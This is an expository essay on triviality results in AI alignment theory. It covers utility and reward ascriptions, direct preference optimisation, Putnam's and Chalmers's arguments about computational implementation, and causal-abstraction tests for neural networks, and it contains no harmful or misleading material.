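# Triviality results in AI alignment theory and the restrictions that avoid them

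## What a triviality result says, and two ways a claim can fail

A triviality result is a proof that a kind of description, when applied without restriction, fits every case. AI alignment theory, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, contains several. They show that any behaviour maximises some utility function (a scoring of outcomes), that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal for some reward (a score for each step), and that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network implements any algorithm that solves the same task. These results are awkward because they concern the descriptions researchers most want to use. An ascription, meaning a claim that a system has a certain goal, reward or algorithm, should help explain why the system acts as it does and help predict what it will do next, but it can do neither if it fits every system.

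Arguments about AI risk, attempts to have machines learn human values, and efforts to read a network's internals all rest on ascriptions. A common argument for the danger of advanced AI starts from the premise that a capable system will behave as a maximiser of some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how a machine that watches people could work out what they want, given that people often act against their own interests. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what it takes to show that a network runs a particular algorithm. For current systems the question is a live one: *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for representations of goals inside the model, partly because measures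 built on behaviour alone have known weaknesses. (The philosopher David Lewis's "triviality results", which concern the probability of sentences of the form "if A, then B", are a different subject.)

### The shared form

Philosophers of computation met a version of this problem decades ago, and *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of how such a result works. A rock in the sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence as a two-state device that flips at every step. On the loosest account of computation, which requires only some mapping under which the physical changes mirror the computational ones, the rock implements that device. If T and T+1 count as 0 and the other two as 1, the same rock goes through 0, 0, 1, 1 instead.

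The example contains something observed (the temperatures), a family of descriptions (the possible sequences of 0s and 1s) and a map that connects them (the grouping). In the strong form of a triviality result, every description fits every observation, given the right map:

*For every observation o and every description d, there is a map m that connects d with o.*

In the weak form the map stays the same throughout, and only the description varies:

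*For every observation o, there is some description d that fits o.*

The strong form makes even a specific ascription empty, because no observation could count against it as long as the map remains open. The weak form makes only the unspecific claim that some description fits empty. For example, "this program maximises its chance of winning at chess" is false of a program that resigns on its first move, but "this program maximises some utility function" is not. Philosophers similarly distinguish the view that every physical system performs every computation from the weaker view that every physical system performs some computation. On the weaker view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, different systems still generally perform different computations, so naming the one a given system performs is still informative.

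### Goals, rewards and algorithms

A state is the situation at a moment, and a history is everything that led up to it. In chess, the state is the current position and the history is the record of all the moves. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) represents a history as an alternating sequence of observations and actions. A policy gives an action for each state or for each history. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees needs only the present state. A shopkeeper who refuses credit to anyone who once failed to pay follows a policy on histories, since such a customer may look like any other today.

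A reward function scores each step, by the state or by the state and action together, and the agent aims for the largest total over time. A utility function gives a single score to a whole outcome or history. An agent that is unsure what will happen maximises its expected utility, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) deliberately keeps histories out of its reward functions, partly because reward usually stands for the immediate worth of a situation. The choice matters because a utility function over histories can depend on anything that ever happened, which a reward function on states cannot do.

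The numbers a utility function assigns carry less information than they seem to. Bowling and colleagues start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that preferences meeting four consistency conditions correspond to a utility function. That function is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, though both measure the same temperatures.

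In this literature, an algorithm is a graph of variables in which each variable's value depends on the values of those before it. One algorithm for a restaurant bill adds the prices of the dishes to get a subtotal, then adds ten per cent. The prices are the inputs, the subtotal is an inner variable and the total is the output. Another algorithm adds ten per cent to the price of each dish and then sums the results. It gives the same total on every bill without computing the subtotal.

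The two procedures give the same results in ordinary use, but we can distinguish them by intervening, which means forcing a variable to take a chosen value and letting the rest of the calculation run. If we replace this table's subtotal with the next table's, the first procedure returns the next table's total. The second procedure has no subtotal to replace. Sutter and colleagues apply the same test to networks. In their sense, a network implements an algorithm if intervening on its activations (the numbers its artificial neurons produce) changes its output in the same way that the matching interventions on the algorithm's variables would change the algorithm's output.

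The results from alignment theory fit this general form. For Armstrong and Mindermann, the observation is a policy, the description is a reward function and the map is a planner. A planner is a function from reward functions to policies that represents how rationally or irrationally an agent pursues its reward. They prove the strong form, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Sutter and colleagues also prove a strong form. Their map is an alignment map, an invertible function that recodes a network's activations so that parts of them can stand for an algorithm's variables. ("Alignment" here does not refer to aligning AI with human values.) The theorem that every behaviour maximises some utility function has the weak form, because the map from utility function to behaviour is always maximisation and only the utility function is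 free.

The theorem about networks is narrower than its slogan. One of its five assumptions is that the network already solves the task, so all the algorithms that might describe the network agree with its outputs. The theorem leaves open how the network computes those outputs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached the same limit in 1988 for physical systems in general. He argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs, but that when the automata do have inputs and outputs, the object implements only the ones that give the right outputs, which are still infinite in number.

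### Emptiness and non-uniqueness

A claim is empty if it excludes no case. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) face this problem in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* when they define an agent as a part of a system that responds rationally to some utility function. Anything meets this definition, because any behaviour is rational under a constant utility function, which scores all outcomes the same. As they observe, modelling something this way yields no false predictions, but no substantial ones either. They therefore add a restriction (a condition that some cases fail to meet), which requires the part's decision rule to differ between at least two settings of the rest of the system. This excludes, for example, a thermostat jammed in the "on" position.

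A claim can be empty without making every claim in the same vocabulary empty. "Some reward function makes this policy optimal" is empty, but stronger claims about rewards can rule things out. Abel and colleagues proved that when a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies, no Markov reward function can express some of these tasks in some environments.

Non-uniqueness is a different failure. Here the claim does exclude some cases, but many rival answers fit the case at hand equally well. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, give a tidy instance. An electronic gate has two inputs and puts out a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for "false", the same gate computes OR. Neither labelling turns it into a gate for "exactly one of the two",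 so the claim that it computes AND or OR has content. Fresco and colleagues insist that the list of physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis which nobody may choose at will, and this is what keeps emptiness out. It does nothing to settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. (A gate that simply reverses its one input computes NOT under either labelling, so the ambiguity is not universal.)

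Goals can be ambiguous in a worse way, because the same behavior can fit two opposite goals. Suppose a chess player can have only two goals, to win or to lose, and can pursue a goal in only two ways, by always choosing the best move for it or always choosing the worst. This gives four descriptions of a player but only two patterns of play, since, if we ignore draws, the worst move for winning is the best move for losing. A player of middling strength fits none of the four descriptions, so the scheme does rule out some behavior. But a player who always makes the worst move for winning fits two of them, an expert who wants to lose and a hopeless player who wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this reversal is always possible. If we replace a reward function with its negative, and the planner with one that treats every reward as its negative, the policy does not change.

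It is just as easy to produce the opposite combination, in which the answer is unique but worthless. Suppose the only possible goal is complete indifference to the result, and every player chooses a best move for that goal. All moves are then equally good, so every style of play fits exactly one description, and it is the same description for all of them.

Strong triviality results involve both failures at once, which is probably why people treat them as one. If every description fits every case, the claim excludes nothing and has as many rivals as possible. But a restriction that makes the claim exclude something may still leave it with rivals, and experiments on small networks suggest that this often happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, which is true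 when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They checked every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could carry the computation from input to output, and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. Each of these allowed, on average, 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms, searched for places in the network where each might sit, and found 159 perfect placements, with some for both algorithms. In all, more than 45,000 explanations passed, and most of them were incompatible with one another.

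Méloux and colleagues found no valid reading for some of the networks they trained in the same series, so these tests were not empty. But the tests lacked identifiability, the property that the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one answer. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. These are all toy networks, so the counts are little evidence of how many readings a large language model would allow. Still, a somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Restricting the map does not guarantee that the surviving answers are right either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that spurious descriptions can pass the intervention test even when alignment maps must be linear, although that condition does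 block the general result about networks and algorithms.

Unlike an empty claim, which is useless to everyone, an ambiguous claim can be harmless. Two utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point represent the same preferences in different units. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions, and physicists accept both. Ambiguity does harm when someone has to act on one of the rival ascriptions and they call for different actions. For example, a friend who wants to help the chess player can't tell from any record of the games whether to teach better moves or leave the player alone.

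### A machine with two rooms

The results and the proposed restrictions are easier to check on a very small example, a machine that moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it takes one of two actions: *stay*, which always leaves it where it is, or *switch*, which always takes it to the other room. The state is the room the machine is in, and a history is the full list of rooms and actions so far. A deterministic policy on states assigns one fixed action to each room, so there are four such policies.

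| Policy | Action in A | Action in B | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | stay | stay | remains wherever it starts |
| Always switch | switch | switch | alternates between the rooms for ever |
| Settle in A | stay | switch | ends up in A and remains there |
| Settle in B | switch | stay | ends up in B and remains there |

Abel and colleagues use an environment of the same size, with four deterministic policies, in one of their examples. Anyone who knows that the machine follows one of the four policies, and has seen it act once in each room, knows its policy completely. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that their observer has the same complete knowledge of a human's policy, so any remaining doubt about the goal cannot come from a lack of behavioural data.

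## Every behaviour maximises some utility, and every policy is optimal for some reward

Anyone who knows a policy completely can write down a utility function that the policy maximises, without knowing what the system is for, or whether it is for anything. In alignment theory the best-known recipe is that of the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action and π for the policy, so that π(h) is the action the policy gives after h. Each step has the utility

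U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise,

and the utility of a whole run is the sum over its steps.

A system that follows π scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum. Over a run of fixed length, therefore, no policy has a higher total than π, and a policy that departs from π during the run has a lower total. This holds even if the environment is random, because π gives an action for every possible observation and the system scores 1 for taking it.

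Shah's examples include a robot that does nothing but twitch, with motors that follow a list of random numbers. It maximises U, because U gives a point for each twitch the robot actually makes. Yet it is quite unlike a robot that aims to twitch as often as possible. A robot with that aim would have a reason to guard its power supply, because it cannot twitch without power, whereas Shah's robot will let anyone unplug it.

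The proof assumes that the system cannot change the length of the run. A researcher who had worked on an earlier version of the construction pointed out this gap to Shah. Suppose the two-room machine starts in A, entering B ends the run, and no run lasts more than ten steps. The machine's policy is to switch on the first step and stay on every later one. If it follows this policy, it scores 1 and the run ends. If it stays on the first step instead, it scores 0 for that step and then 1 for each of the next nine, because the policy is to stay on those steps. Departing from the policy therefore earns 9 points and following it earns 1, so the policy does not maximise the utility function built from it.

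The remedy is to score every step after the first departure as 0 too. A step then earns a point only if π would produce the whole history through that step, and the machine that stays on the first step gets no points. Shah replied that he had assumed an infinite horizon, meaning runs that never end, and that either version works there. Endless runs are usually scored by counting each step for a fraction γ of the one before, so the policy's total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total. A departure loses points, and the machine can't make them up by running longer because every run is already endless.

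### Earlier versions

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already used the stricter condition in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed to learn a reward function from a user's feedback and then train an agent to maximise it, and they wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and suppose H is not empty. If a reward function gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far is in H, then every optimal policy keeps the agent within H. This proves that a suitable reward function exists but doesn't help to find it. Leike and colleagues themselves call the example trivial, and add that a learned model might be unable to represent such a reward function, need too much data to learn it, or generalise badly.

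Daniel Dewey gave an older version in an early draft of *Learning What to Value*, which Welch and Tyler (2011) were arguing about in an internet newsgroup by April of that year. His utility function gives the whole history a single score, 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken and 0 otherwise, so the problem of early departures doesn't arise. The result that every agent is a utility maximiser was inconvenient for Dewey, because he had described a characteristic way in which reward maximisers behave and wanted to do the same for utility maximisers.

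One critic named this kind of function after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The critic objected that the function predicts nothing because nobody can calculate it except in hindsight. This is not quite right, since an observer who has the policy can calculate the function in advance. To make the forecast, the observer looks up the action that the policy gives, assigns it a 1 and every other action a 0, and then searches for the action with the highest score, which is the one already looked up.

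### Rewards on states

It might seem that the trouble comes from letting utility depend on the entire past. For policies on states, however, a reward on states and actions is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann define, for any such policy π,

R(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

They pair this indicator reward with an agent that considers only the next reward, so the agent does what π does. The result also holds for an agent that plans ahead in an environment that never ends because, as before, π earns the maximum reward at every step. Shah's construction is the same reward with the whole history in place of the state.

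The indicator rewards for the two-room machine are as follows.

| Policy | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Settle in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Settle in B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the reward is the one for "settle in A", γ = 0.9, and the machine starts in B. A machine that settles in A earns 1 at every step, for a total of 10. One that always switches earns 1 at every other step, for a total of about 5.3. The other two policies keep the machine in B and earn nothing. The same calculation for each row of the table shows that the row's policy totals 10 under that row's reward from either room, which is the highest total possible.

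If the machine starts in A, though, "always stay" also totals 10 under this reward. It differs from "settle in A" only in what it does in room B, which neither policy ever reaches from A, so the two policies would have equal totals under any other reward too. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent cannot reach.

A shorter proof of the theorem uses a reward that works like the constant utility function. Let the reward be 0 for every action in every state. Every policy then earns a total of 0, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward is a persistent problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's reward from its behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that it is always a possible solution, whatever the agent did.

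The zero reward fails as an explanation because it makes behaviour irrelevant, and the indicator reward fails because it only copies the behaviour. A fix for one problem therefore need not fix the other. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who met the problem in 2000, looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Merely requiring the observed policy to beat its rivals rules out the zero reward, under which all policies tie. It doesn't rule out the indicator reward, under which the observed policy beats every policy that acts differently in a state the observed policy visits.

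The theorem covers single policies and does not extend to sets of them. Suppose a designer wants "settle in A" and "settle in B" to be optimal from either room and the other two policies not to be. If both are optimal, then staying and switching are equally good in each room, so "always stay" and "always switch" are optimal too. Abel and colleagues found the same obstacle in their own two-state example. They also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. The more the policies in a set differed, the smaller the share of sets that a reward could express.

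### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires

All this seems to clash with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, since four conditions that an agent can fail ought to exclude something.

The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, define a lottery as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30 per cent chance of a cherry and a 70 per cent chance of an apple. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, it also prefers L to N. Continuity means that if the agent ranks M between L and N, it considers some gamble between L and N exactly as good as M. Independence means that if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability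 p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected value of u.

The standard example of a failure is a trader who prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, the trader pays to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, losing three pennies in total. If the outcomes are fruits, these preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function represents them.

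If the outcomes are whole histories, the violation disappears. "An apple, after no trades" and "an apple, after three trades and three pennies" are now two outcomes, and a trader can rank the second above the first without violating the theorem's conditions. We can construct suitable preferences for any behaviour. We give a history the value 1 if every action in it is one that the trader's policy gives, and 0 otherwise, and rank lotteries by their chance of yielding a 1. This ranking compares expected values of a function on outcomes, so by the theorem it meets all four conditions. The trader's policy yields a 1 with certainty, so no policy ranks above it.

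This does not weaken the theorem, which starts from preferences. An observer of behaviour sees only choices, and can show that an agent is inconsistent only by seeing it treat the same outcome in two different ways. That cannot happen when the outcomes are whole histories, because whole histories do not recur. Seen from the start of a run, a policy is a single choice among lotteries over histories, so there is no second choice for it to contradict.

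Shah made this point against the argument that a very capable AI would leave no exploitable inconsistency in its behaviour, would therefore look like a maximiser of expected utility, and would therefore be dangerous, as an agent single-mindedly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would be. The middle step is true, but it is also true of the twitching robot, so it doesn't show that the AI would be dangerous. That conclusion needs a separate reason to think the AI would pursue such a goal. Shah's critics answer that the argument was always about agents that care how the world turns out. This premise does exclude some cases, but it needs its own defence.

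### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 a version of the result became a practical method for training language models. Unlike the policies above, a language model gives probabilities rather than a single action. The indicator reward works badly for such policies. If the reward is 1 for every answer the model sometimes gives, the model is optimal, but so is any other model that gives the same answers in different proportions. Training on human feedback normally includes a penalty that removes this ambiguity.

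The usual procedure starts from a reference model and a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the new model gives answer y, and ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. For each prompt, training aims to maximise the average, over the new model's answers, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the reference. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, so the second term penalises the new model for differing from the reference. The positive number β scales this penalty.

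Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. Multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divide by their sum, Z(x), so that the results add up to 1. Call this new distribution q:

q(y|x) = ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( q(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

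If we substitute this expression for r into the training objective, the reference model cancels, leaving β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from q. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. So q is the only optimal policy.

The same equation also works in reverse. For any language model π, we can define the reward as β log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ). Z(x) is then the sum of the model's probabilities, which is 1, so q equals π. The model is therefore the unique optimum for the reward defined from it.

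Rafailov and colleagues state one condition, that the reference model give every answer a probability above zero. If it gave an answer zero probability, a new model that ever used that answer would incur an infinite penalty, which no finite reward could offset. The new model must also give every answer a probability above zero, or the logarithm has no finite value. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the reward is unique apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes the reward for every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it affects neither the best policy nor anyone's choice between two answers.

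Suppose a model can give only three answers when someone asks what to cook, and let β be 0.1. The table gives the model's implied rewards for two reference models, using natural logarithms.

| Answer | Model | Reference 1 | Reward 1 | Reference 2 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.90 | −0.012 |
| Salad | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.069 | 0.08 | 0.063 |
| Pizza | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.139 | 0.02 | 0.092 |

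With the first reference, the model's average reward minus its penalty is exactly 0. A model that matched the reference would have no penalty but an average reward of −0.025. One that always answered "soup" would have an average reward of 0.047 and a penalty of 0.069, for a net of −0.022. Both do worse than the original model, as the derivation implies.

This result is useful in practice because β log Z(x) depends only on x, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. A common assumption about human judgement is that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on this difference. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore adjust the language model directly until its implied rewards matched people's recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. When they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the new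 method's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the standard method.

The subtitle of their paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". This is mathematically correct, but it is also true of a network with random weights that produces gibberish, which is the unique optimum for a reward that favours that gibberish. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q**, extended the result from whole answers to single tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. For any language model, there is some reward on tokens for which the model's raw next-token scores are the best possible estimates of total future reward, including the penalty. They warn that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved, as one would expect of a function that has to fit any model.

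The implied reward depends on the reference as well as the model. In the table, the first reference makes soup the best answer and pizza the worst, and the second reverses the order, although the model is the same throughout and suggests soup four times out of five. If the rewards were the model's wishes, it would both most want to say "soup" and most want to say "pizza". The rewards instead measure how the model differs from the reference. Once we fix the reference and β, this description of the model is unique, but it still rules out no behaviour.

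The claim that a trained model's implied rewards match the preferences of the people who judged its answers is more specific, and new judgements could show it to be false. That result would be evidence about how well the training worked, but not about whether the model wants anything.

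## Every network implements every algorithm

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued against the hope that looking inside a physical object could reveal what its behaviour alone cannot. Philosophers had this hope for physical objects in general long before anyone had it for neural networks. It might seem reasonable because an algorithm describes how a system does something, whereas utility functions and rewards describe what it does.

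Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of having the right functional organisation, whatever the material. On the computational version of this view, anything that runs the right program has a mind. Putnam claimed that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. The object must be an open system, meaning that the outside world acts on it, but almost every object is. If Putnam was right, a rock runs whatever program a mind runs, so either the rock has a mind or functionalism is false.

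### Putnam's proof

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, illustrates the proof with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, for four steps, and a rock observed for four minutes. The rock looks the same throughout, but its atoms are moving, and gravity and radiation from outside keep changing it. Putnam argues that, as a result, the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let r1 be the set of exact states it passes through in the first minute, r2 the set for the second minute, and so on. No state belongs to more than one of these sets.

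The rock has gone through r1, r2, r3 and r4. Let A mean "in r1 or r3" and B mean "in r2 or r4". The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. To match an automaton that goes through A, B, C, C instead, we let A be r1, B be r2 and C be "r3 or r4". This always works because we group the states after the run, and the rock never returns to a state we have already assigned to something else. John Searle similarly claimed, without proof, that a wall contains so many moving particles that some pattern in their motion must match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

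Anyone who objects that "r1 or r3" is not a real physical state has to explain what makes Putnam's groupings worse than ones we already accept. Sprevak points out that a rock's thermal energy also lumps together countless different arrangements of its particles, and that many states of an ordinary computer are collections of different electrical signals in different components.

### What would have happened otherwise

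David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects to the link between one state and the next, not to the groupings. He argues that a rock implements the automaton only if it goes to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. It is not enough that B happened to follow A. Putnam's proof doesn't show that the rock meets this requirement. With slightly different sunlight in the second minute, the rock might have ended up in a state outside all four sets. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but his argument assumes that we also know everything that will act on the rock during that next minute.

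The proof also leaves out any state that the automaton did not reach. Suppose the automaton has two more states, with C leading to D and D leading to A. A run that starts in A never visits C or D, so Putnam's grouping assigns no states of the rock to them. The rock matches only a trace, the record of a single run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

Chalmers then shows that his objection fails for a rock that has a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever position someone sets it to. Most physical systems probably contain both. The table assigns a state of the automaton to each combination of clock state and dial position.

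| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

The dial is actually at 1, so the rock goes through A, B, A, B. But if it had been in state C, with the dial at 2 and the clock at 1, it would have gone to D and then A, as the automaton requires. Every statement of the form "if it were in this state, it would go to that one" is therefore true, as long as the clock never stops. So requiring these statements to be true does not block triviality by itself, although it is often the first restriction people propose.

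Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe anything interesting, since they can only follow a fixed path until they start to repeat themselves. With inputs, the path branches, and a system implements the automaton only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. For automata with inputs, Putnam made only the weaker claim that a system implements every one that matches its own inputs and outputs. His construction doesn't establish even that, because it covers only the inputs that actually arrived.

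But this claim also holds if we add a little equipment to the system. If a system keeps a record of all its inputs, then every possible sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can assign those states to the automaton's states as we please. For example, suppose one machine outputs zero for every number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a tape recorder to the first machine, it implements the second. Chalmers accepts this result, though he finds it counterintuitive.

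He solves this by requiring states to have parts. In his "combinatorial state automaton", a state is a list such as [2, 1, 3], and a rule determines each new entry from the previous state's entries and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each entry corresponds to a separate region of the system and the system would follow the rule for every combination of entries, including those that never occur. A record of past inputs no longer helps, because the correct next state of one part depends on the current states of the others.

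A cheat is still possible if every part records the entire previous state of every other part. But a system with three parts would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton this way. He admits that such a system would count as an implementation under his definition, that it should not, and that he doesn't know exactly which further condition would exclude it.

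### The dispute over Chalmers's conditions

In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop tries to revive Putnam's argument by fixing the input. Alan Turing described a wheel that turns a third of a revolution every second unless someone applies a brake. Each position of the wheel has two possible successors, depending on the brake. Once we know that the brake stayed off, the wheel just repeats positions 1, 2, 3, and Putnam's grouping can match that sequence to the states of a rock. The same holds for a program running on a known input. Bishop argues that if running a certain program were enough to make a robot conscious, the same sequence of computational states, and so the same experiences, would occur in every open physical system.

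Chalmers had already rejected the idea that a sequence of states is enough, since a videotape of someone's life could go through a corresponding sequence without being a cognitive system. Philosophers disagree about whether a present experience can depend on things that would have happened but didn't, and the answer determines which of the two is right about consciousness. However, Bishop's argument leaves us with too little to explain or predict a system. A description that matches one run on one known input doesn't show how the system would respond to any other input, which is usually what we want to learn from an algorithm.

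Sprevak criticises the demand for separate parts. Without it, combinatorial automata are just ordinary automata in another notation. We can turn the list [2, 1, 3] into the number 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1500 and recover the list by factorising, so a machine whose states are lists is equivalent to one whose states are numbers. The requirement of separate regions is supposed to distinguish the two, but Sprevak argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because a real computer can store several quantities in the same place, for example as different frequencies in one medium. To show that it isn't sufficient, Sprevak divides an object into neighbouring regions. By Putnam's proof, each region implements any automaton, and if we count whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs, the regions together implement any combinatorial automaton.

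The example of frequencies is convincing, and Chalmers mentions a similar one, virtual memory, in which a computer moves a value from one location to another as it works. The argument about neighbouring regions is weaker because it covers only what the regions actually do. Sprevak says that extending it to what they would have done is not hard, but does not carry out the extension, and the size of the system caused a problem at this same step before. Even so, Sprevak is surely right that the defence now depends entirely on what counts as an independent part, and that nobody has a definition that excludes the rock but admits every genuine computer.

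### Causal abstraction

The same problem arises in practice with neural networks. Researchers can read every activation, change any of them and rerun the network as often as they like, so they don't have to guess what a change would do. But the separate parts are hard to find, because a single neuron often contributes to several unrelated things and the information about one thing is often spread over many neurons.

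Sutter and colleagues count a network as implementing an algorithm only if interventions on the two match, a relation called causal abstraction. In their initial, strict version, a map translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Each variable of the algorithm has its own separate group of neurons, and changing that group has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. Chalmers set a similar requirement for physical systems.

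Because networks spread information across neurons, researchers usually work with a looser version. They first use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to recode a layer's activations as an equally long list of new numbers. The variables then need separate places only in the recoded list and can overlap to any extent in the network itself.

The standard test is an interchange intervention. To check whether part of a network represents the subtotal of a restaurant bill, we run the network on two bills and recode both sets of activations with the alignment map. We then replace the first bill's "subtotal" numbers with the second's, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. The algorithm predicts that the network will output the second bill's total. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the algorithm's prediction is correct.

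All the swapped values come from actual inputs, so the test is easier to pass than one that allows any value. It is still far more demanding than any test Putnam's rock had to pass, because it covers every combination of values that the inputs can produce.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that if nothing limits the alignment map except invertibility, then under five assumptions the network passes this test perfectly for any algorithm that solves its task. The assumptions are:

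1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, and of digital images of a given size.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, there are some activations from which the rest of the network would give that answer as its clear first choice. These activations need not arise from any real input.
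4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, meets the second assumption with probability 1 when its weights are random, even though that assumption sounds the most doubtful. The third can fail in theory because some language models may be unable to produce certain words whatever their activations, but this seems to be rare in practice.

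A network with a single layer of two neurons is enough to show the main idea of the proof. Suppose the network calculates restaurant bills with a 10% service charge, choosing its answer from a list of possible totals. Table 1 ordered dishes priced at 10 and 20, so its total is 33. Table 2 ordered dishes priced at 40 and 10, so its total is 55. The construction has three steps.

The alignment map first gives each bill's activations a code in which no number appears in the same position as in any other bill's code. Table 1 might get (0.1, 0.2) and table 2 might get (0.3, 0.4). There are always enough codes, because the bills are countable and the real numbers are not. Either number in a code then identifies the whole bill, and so determines the value of every variable in any algorithm for calculating it.

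We let the first number stand for the variable we want to test and keep the second as the spare. If we swap table 2's first number into table 1's code, we get (0.3, 0.2). No real bill has this code, but it identifies both bills it came from, so we can work out what any algorithm would output after the swap.

| Algorithm | Variable we swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Add the dishes, then add service | subtotal (50) | 55 |
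| Add service to each dish, then add them | first dish with service (44) | 44 + 22 = 66 |

Finally, we choose which activations the hybrid should turn back into. We can choose freely because no real bill has this code. The network implements the algorithm with a subtotal if we choose activations from which it answers 55, and the algorithm without one if we choose activations from which it answers 66. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. Each answer has uncountably many of them, because small changes in the activations don't alter a clear first choice. Since there are only countably many hybrids, each can have its own activations, as an invertible map requires. In a deeper network, we repeat the construction layer by layer and use the spare neurons to carry the earlier values forward.

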